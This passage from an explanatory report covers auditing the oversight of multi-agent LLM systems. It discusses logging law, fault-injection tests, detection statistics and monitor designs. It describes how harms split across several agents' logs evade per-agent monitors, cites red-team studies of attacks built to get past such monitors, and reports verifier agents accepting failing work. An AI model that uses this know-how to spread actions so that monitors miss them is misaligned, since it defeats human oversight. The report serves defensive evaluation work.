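- **Boundary conditions:** no agent may commit to a purchase without confirming its current spending limit.

The boundary condition would prevent the overspending. The other three would not reveal the shared building, because neither agent mentions an address.

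A log of interactions also doesn't show how agents used what they read. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), groups of four agents could read and write a common store. One agent read the value 77, which another agent had written, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. The study's measure counts this as one agent accessing another's information, even though the agent rejected what it read. Counting reads couldn't show whether an entry changed what its reader did, so the researchers had to intervene in the runs to find out.

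Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite research on German gas stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. These algorithms were not language models. Each could respond to the others' prices, but they had no explicit way to communicate, so a log of messages between them would have been empty.

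Bohr's live monitoring could include prices as well as messages. Whoever ran it would still have to judge whether prices rose together because of coordination or because everyone's costs had gone up. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of research it wants to fund, includes methods for detecting collusion from partial observations, ideally with tools that preserve privacy.

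### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging and oversight requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The providers that develop them and the deployers that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

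*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission website, interprets the logging duty in Article 12 as requiring tamper-evident records that link each action to an agent, a decision and the evidence behind it. Such records would be very useful to an overseer, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require them.

These duties fall on each company separately. The Act has no general rule that two companies must combine their logs when their agents deal with each other. Authorities can request logs from providers, which might let them connect the records after an incident but not prevent it. Buying backup storage probably isn't high-risk, so the duties would not apply to it.

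The timetable has also been in dispute. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A company should confirm which date applies before it relies on a supplier's legal duty to keep logs.

The framework by Reid and colleagues lists measures that companies can write into their agreements, such as signed logs, shared incident reports and a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. It creates no legal duties in Australia, prescribes no specific controls and doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

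The marketplace's own rules would probably have to protect the storage purchase. They could require both agents to confirm their current authority before committing, which would catch the $15,000 price. They could also delay the order for a day while an auditor compares the two addresses, and let the buyer cancel without penalty if the addresses match.

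## Testing whether the oversight works

The company could adopt all of these measures and still not know whether they would have saved the payments. The usual test is to put an error into one agent's work and see whether the monitor raises an alert. This shows whether the monitor recognizes a fault when it has all the evidence. But the evidence of the danger to the payments was spread across three logs that each looked normal, so a monitor could pass the test every time and still miss that danger.

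*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two abilities can differ. In the study, nine language models approved or blocked a scheduling assistant's actions. The assistant may tell others when its user is free, but the reasons for busy slots are private and must not affect which times it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, but together they suggest that the private reason changed the offer.

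All nine models blocked an openly forbidden action in all 30 trials. When they judged the two runs one action at a time, eight never objected. The ninth objected in 3 of 30 trials, apparently from general caution, since it also blocked a harmless run. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the problem every time and one flagged it 17 times. The test used two runs of one agent rather than logs from two agents, but in both cases the fault appears only when somebody compares the records. Pandey and colleagues also prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind.

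Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give a limit for monitors that do raise false alarms. Suppose that the probability of any observation in one agent's records differs by at most ε between harmful and harmless cases. Then for a monitor that sees only those records,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε.

If ε is 5%, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless cases can detect at most 6% of harmful ones, however capable it is.

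### Planting faults with divided evidence

A better test is to plant the same fault several times, varying how many agents hold the evidence. The company can do this in a rehearsal, with fake payments and a delete command that only renames the table. The results below are invented.

| Version | Where the evidence is | Runs with a correct alert, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One log (the control) | One agent pauses the backups, finds the missing rows and has orders to delete the table | 27 |
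| Two logs | One agent pauses the backups and finds the rows, and another has orders to delete | 21 |
| Three logs | The backup, checking and cleanup agents, as in the real migration | 12 |
| Four logs | The same, but the checking agent lists only row numbers and a copying agent's log has their dates | 8 |

The danger is the same in every version, so the drop from 27 to 12 measures how much worse the monitor does when three agents hold the evidence instead of one. The drop is 50 percentage points, though with so few runs the true figure could be from about 26 to 67. An alert should count only if it identifies the threatened loss, since an alert about something else would not have saved the payments.

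The company also needs to test near misses, such as a migration in which the backups stop but somebody makes a fresh copy on Wednesday. A monitor that raises an alert whenever backups stop would do well in the table but would raise false alarms on the near misses.

Everything else should stay the same across versions, including the amount of text. On one benchmark of agents' records, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only a record's length scored 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to chance when the harmful and harmless records had the same length.

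To find out why detection drops, the company can give the monitor only the three relevant logs. If the monitor then detects the danger, its problem was finding the logs; otherwise, it can't connect them. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong monitor flagged 82% of harmful jobs done by one agent. When jobs were split among several agents, it flagged 41% if it read their records together and 3% if it read each agent's records separately. So about half of the drop in detection remained even when the monitor had every relevant record. These were worst cases, designed to get past a monitor that reads one agent at a time, and honest mistakes may be easier to catch.

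In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in detection when misuse was spread over several user accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, their standard monitor caught almost every case that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over more than one.

A monitor can fairly be said to have missed a fault only if the fault took effect. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 29,000 team runs, including runs with faults planted in the messages between agents and matching runs without faults. They analyzed only the 15,882 faults that reached the intended point in the run. Among failed runs with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of failure. That share was 76% when the fault was a message with part of its content missing. Faults like these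 are useful for testing a monitor because no error message will reveal them.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can plant faults in agents' messages, model calls and tool calls. The tool stores paired traces of the runs with and without the fault, but people still have to compare them.

A monitor might also miss a fault because it ignores the records. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers added a nonsense word, "zorblax", to the evidence and to one of several candidate descriptions. Their monitors almost always picked that description. The company could put such a word in the backup agent's log and ask the monitor which log contains it.

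### What thirty successes prove

Suppose the monitor catches all 30 faults in one version. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of this would be (1 − *m*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

So at 95% confidence, the monitor could still miss about one fault in ten. Medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common an unobserved side effect could be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30.

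| Faults planted | Faults missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 80 | 0 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

These figures assume independent tests. Pandey and colleagues ran ten scenarios three times each, for 30 trials, and they point out that repetition measures stability without adding coverage. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same scenario, 30 such trials provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit is 26%.

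### Asking about the joint state

The next part of the audit adapts SAGAT, an awareness test that pauses a task and questions the person doing it. In a rehearsal, the company can stop all forty agents to question the overseer, and it already knows the correct answers. During the real migration, it can save a consistent snapshot, cover the overseer's screen for two minutes of questions while a colleague takes over, and work out the correct answers later from the saved records.

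Each question should need facts from at least two agents:

- Which payments exist only in the old table?
- Which planned action would be harmless if the backups were running?
- If nobody steps in, what will the company have lost by Friday morning?

The company can ask an automated monitor the same questions. If the monitor raised no alert but answers correctly, it had the evidence but nothing prompted it to check for this harm, so a standing instruction to do so may be enough. If it answers incorrectly, it needs better records or a better way to combine them.

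Human overseers should also say how confident they are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any outward sign of failure. People often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it. The scoring should therefore rank an overseer who answers "I don't know" about the backups above one who is wrongly sure they are running.

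### Reconstructing finished runs

In the third part, reviewers who didn't watch a rehearsal read its records and write down what happened. The company scores how much of the account is right, how long it took, and how many handoffs the reviewers missed. It should also ask which messages an agent needed but never received. A reviewer of the migration might find that the checking agent gave the missing rows to a copying agent, but fail to notice that nobody told the cleanup agent about them.

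Tests of oversight need to score accuracy separately from speed and user satisfaction, because those can improve when accuracy doesn't. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster with a new interface and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Measuring only speed or satisfaction would have made the interface look like a success.

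*DiLLS* (2026) is a model for a small reconstruction test. Its researchers ran Magentic-One on 50 benchmark questions, chose suitable cases, and recruited 12 people with experience of multi-agent systems to diagnose them. A test with 12 people can reveal what is confusing about a display, but it is too small to detect a modest difference between two displays.

Counts from real work suggest that people catch a minority of agents' errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on a person who supervised a team of agents in three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors, often with the help of charts. Such counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, whereas in a test with planted faults, the company knows how many it planted.

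Agents can be unreliable reviewers. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents assigned to verify their teammates' work accepted 49% of the work that failed the benchmark's grading.

### Removing one source of records

A poor score in any of these tests could come from thin records or a weak method, and *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score alone can't show which. The company can find out which it is by repeating the questions about the joint state, leaving out one source of records each time.

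| Record removed | What the overseer can no longer establish from the records | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The backup agent's log | Why the backups stopped, and whether the agent means to restart them | Asking the agent |
| The backup service's log | Whether any other agent made a copy | Complete logs from all forty agents |
| The checking agent's log | Which rows are missing | A new comparison of the databases |
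| The cleanup agent's instructions | That the table will go on Thursday night whatever happens | Asking the agent, then checking its settings |

As on the overseer's display, the right answer to a question that the remaining records don't settle is "unknown".

Removing one source at a time can miss a weakness, because two sources may record the same event. Both the backup agent's log and the backup service's log show the pause, so the overseer can lose either one and still know about the pause. If both logs pass through the same collector, one fault in it would remove both. The company should therefore also test removing each group of records that could fail at once.

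Pandey and colleagues tried something similar with a program that searches for violations a monitor can't detect. When they removed the label that states an action's purpose, every monitoring design that used the label missed one more type of violation. Restoring the label brought back the original results. In Kitaoka and colleagues' tests, the monitor fully explained what a team had done in 31% of readings, but in only 1.4% when one necessary agent's log was missing.

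Counting what the logs contain is a weaker test. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports that standard logs contained 25% of the relevant information about planted failures and fuller logs contained 75%. The researchers determined both figures by choosing what to log, so the figures don't measure how much the fuller logs improved diagnosis.

### How many alerts are real

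A monitor with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts and 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones,

so only 9/109, or about 8%, are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewers would spend nine hours a day on them, and one harmful run would still get through.

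Solomon and colleagues built an anomaly detector with a 27% false-alarm rate. At that rate, only about one alert in 270 would be real in this company, even if the detector caught every harmful run. Their extra step for dismissing harmless cases would raise the share of real alerts to about one in 110.

A second check on each alert filters out false alerts, but it also dismisses some real ones. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alerts remain each day. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, but the company catches 81% of harmful runs instead of 90%.

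Some companies already operate at much lower alert rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across tens of millions of runs, or at most about one per 10,000 runs. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. A low alert rate keeps the workload manageable, but it doesn't show how many harmful runs the monitor missed.

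### Which designs detect which facts

The table rates seven monitoring designs on the five kinds of fact. E marks ratings based on experiments, and R marks those based on reasoning, including mathematical proofs.

| Design | Inside one agent | Total | Relation between agents | Order in time | Something that did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor per agent | Good (E) | Good if the monitors signal as the total grows (R) | Poor (E) | Poor (R) | Poor, unless only one agent could have acted (R) |
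| The orchestrator's report | Only what the agent reports (R) | Good if agents report their amounts (R) | Poor (R) | Poor (R) | Poor (R) |
| A tree of summaries | Partial (R) | Good if every summary includes the figure (R) | Poor without a list of details to keep (R) | Poor unless summaries keep the evidence of order (R) | Poor (R) |
| One monitor that searches all the logs | Good (R) | Good (R) | Partial, once it has the right logs (E) | Good if the logs link messages (R) | Good if the logs are complete (R) |
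| Monitors with overlapping scopes | Good (R) | Partial, unless they share figures (R) | Partial, for agents that share a monitor (E) | Partial, for agents that share a monitor (R) | Poor (R) |
| An anomaly detector for the whole team | Partial (E) | Partial (R) | Partial (R) | Partial (R) | Partial (R) |
| A fixed check for a known harm | Good (R) | Good (R) | Good (R) | Good (R) | Good (R) |

Only five of the 35 ratings are based on experiments, and none of those concerns order or absence. The two partial ratings for relations come from tests in which researchers gave the monitor the right records, so they don't show whether the monitor would have found those records itself. The last row applies only to harms that somebody foresaw, and only if the check can read the records it needs.

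The closest published tests each cover part of this audit. Kitaoka and colleagues compared concentrated with divided evidence and left out one agent's log, but their agents were hiding what they did. Brown and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across user accounts. Zhou and colleagues planted non-deceptive communication faults in whole teams, but studied how the teams coped, not whether an outside overseer could work out what had happened. Solomon and colleagues tested a monitor on whole teams, but did not also test it with all the evidence in one log.

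### Planted faults and real ones

The person who plants a fault already knows which facts belong together, so the test is biased toward dangers that somebody can imagine. It is also biased toward faults that are easy to make. Solomon and colleagues note that attacks hidden in a request or on a web page are easier to produce than invented facts or biased answers, which depend on the model's own weaknesses. The company can ask people who didn't design the monitor to write the faults, and keep the details from the monitor's designers until the test is over.

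Planting can also leave traces that real faults don't have. Zhao and colleagues accept a planted fault as evidence only if it passes five tests:

1. It matches a documented way for agents to fail.
2. A simple program can't find it from traces of the planting.
3. Runs with and without the fault look alike overall.
4. The label doesn't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that it is a real fault.

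Neither of their own two sets of planted faults passed all five. In one set, every altered record broke a pattern that all the clean records followed, so a program that checked only for that pattern found every fault. In a different part of their data, unnecessary permissions always came after the necessary one, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm.

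Replaying past incidents avoids some of these problems because nobody invented the incidents for the test. OpenAI tested a new monitor on a small set of internal situations where a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. But a company can replay only the incidents it knows about, which leaves out whatever its earlier monitoring missed.

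People also learn what to expect from the test. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Some of that gain may be real skill, but some may come from expecting a defect, which an overseer would not do in routine work. Using each fault only once and hiding a few faults among many normal runs gives a more realistic score.

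The size of a rehearsal also matters, because with only three agents the monitor can read every log and doesn't have to search. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, Brown and colleagues' improved monitor caught about 85% of the attacks while flagging roughly 3% of the harmless conversations. With a hundred for each harmful one, it had to flag 4.3% of the harmless conversations to catch the same share of attacks.

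*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences, and checking whether different methods agree. A year later, Reid and colleagues still listed the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps in method. For the migration, the company could run the three-log version with 3, 10 and then 40 agents. If detection falls at each step, the company has no basis for assuming that the same monitor would work for a team of 1,000.
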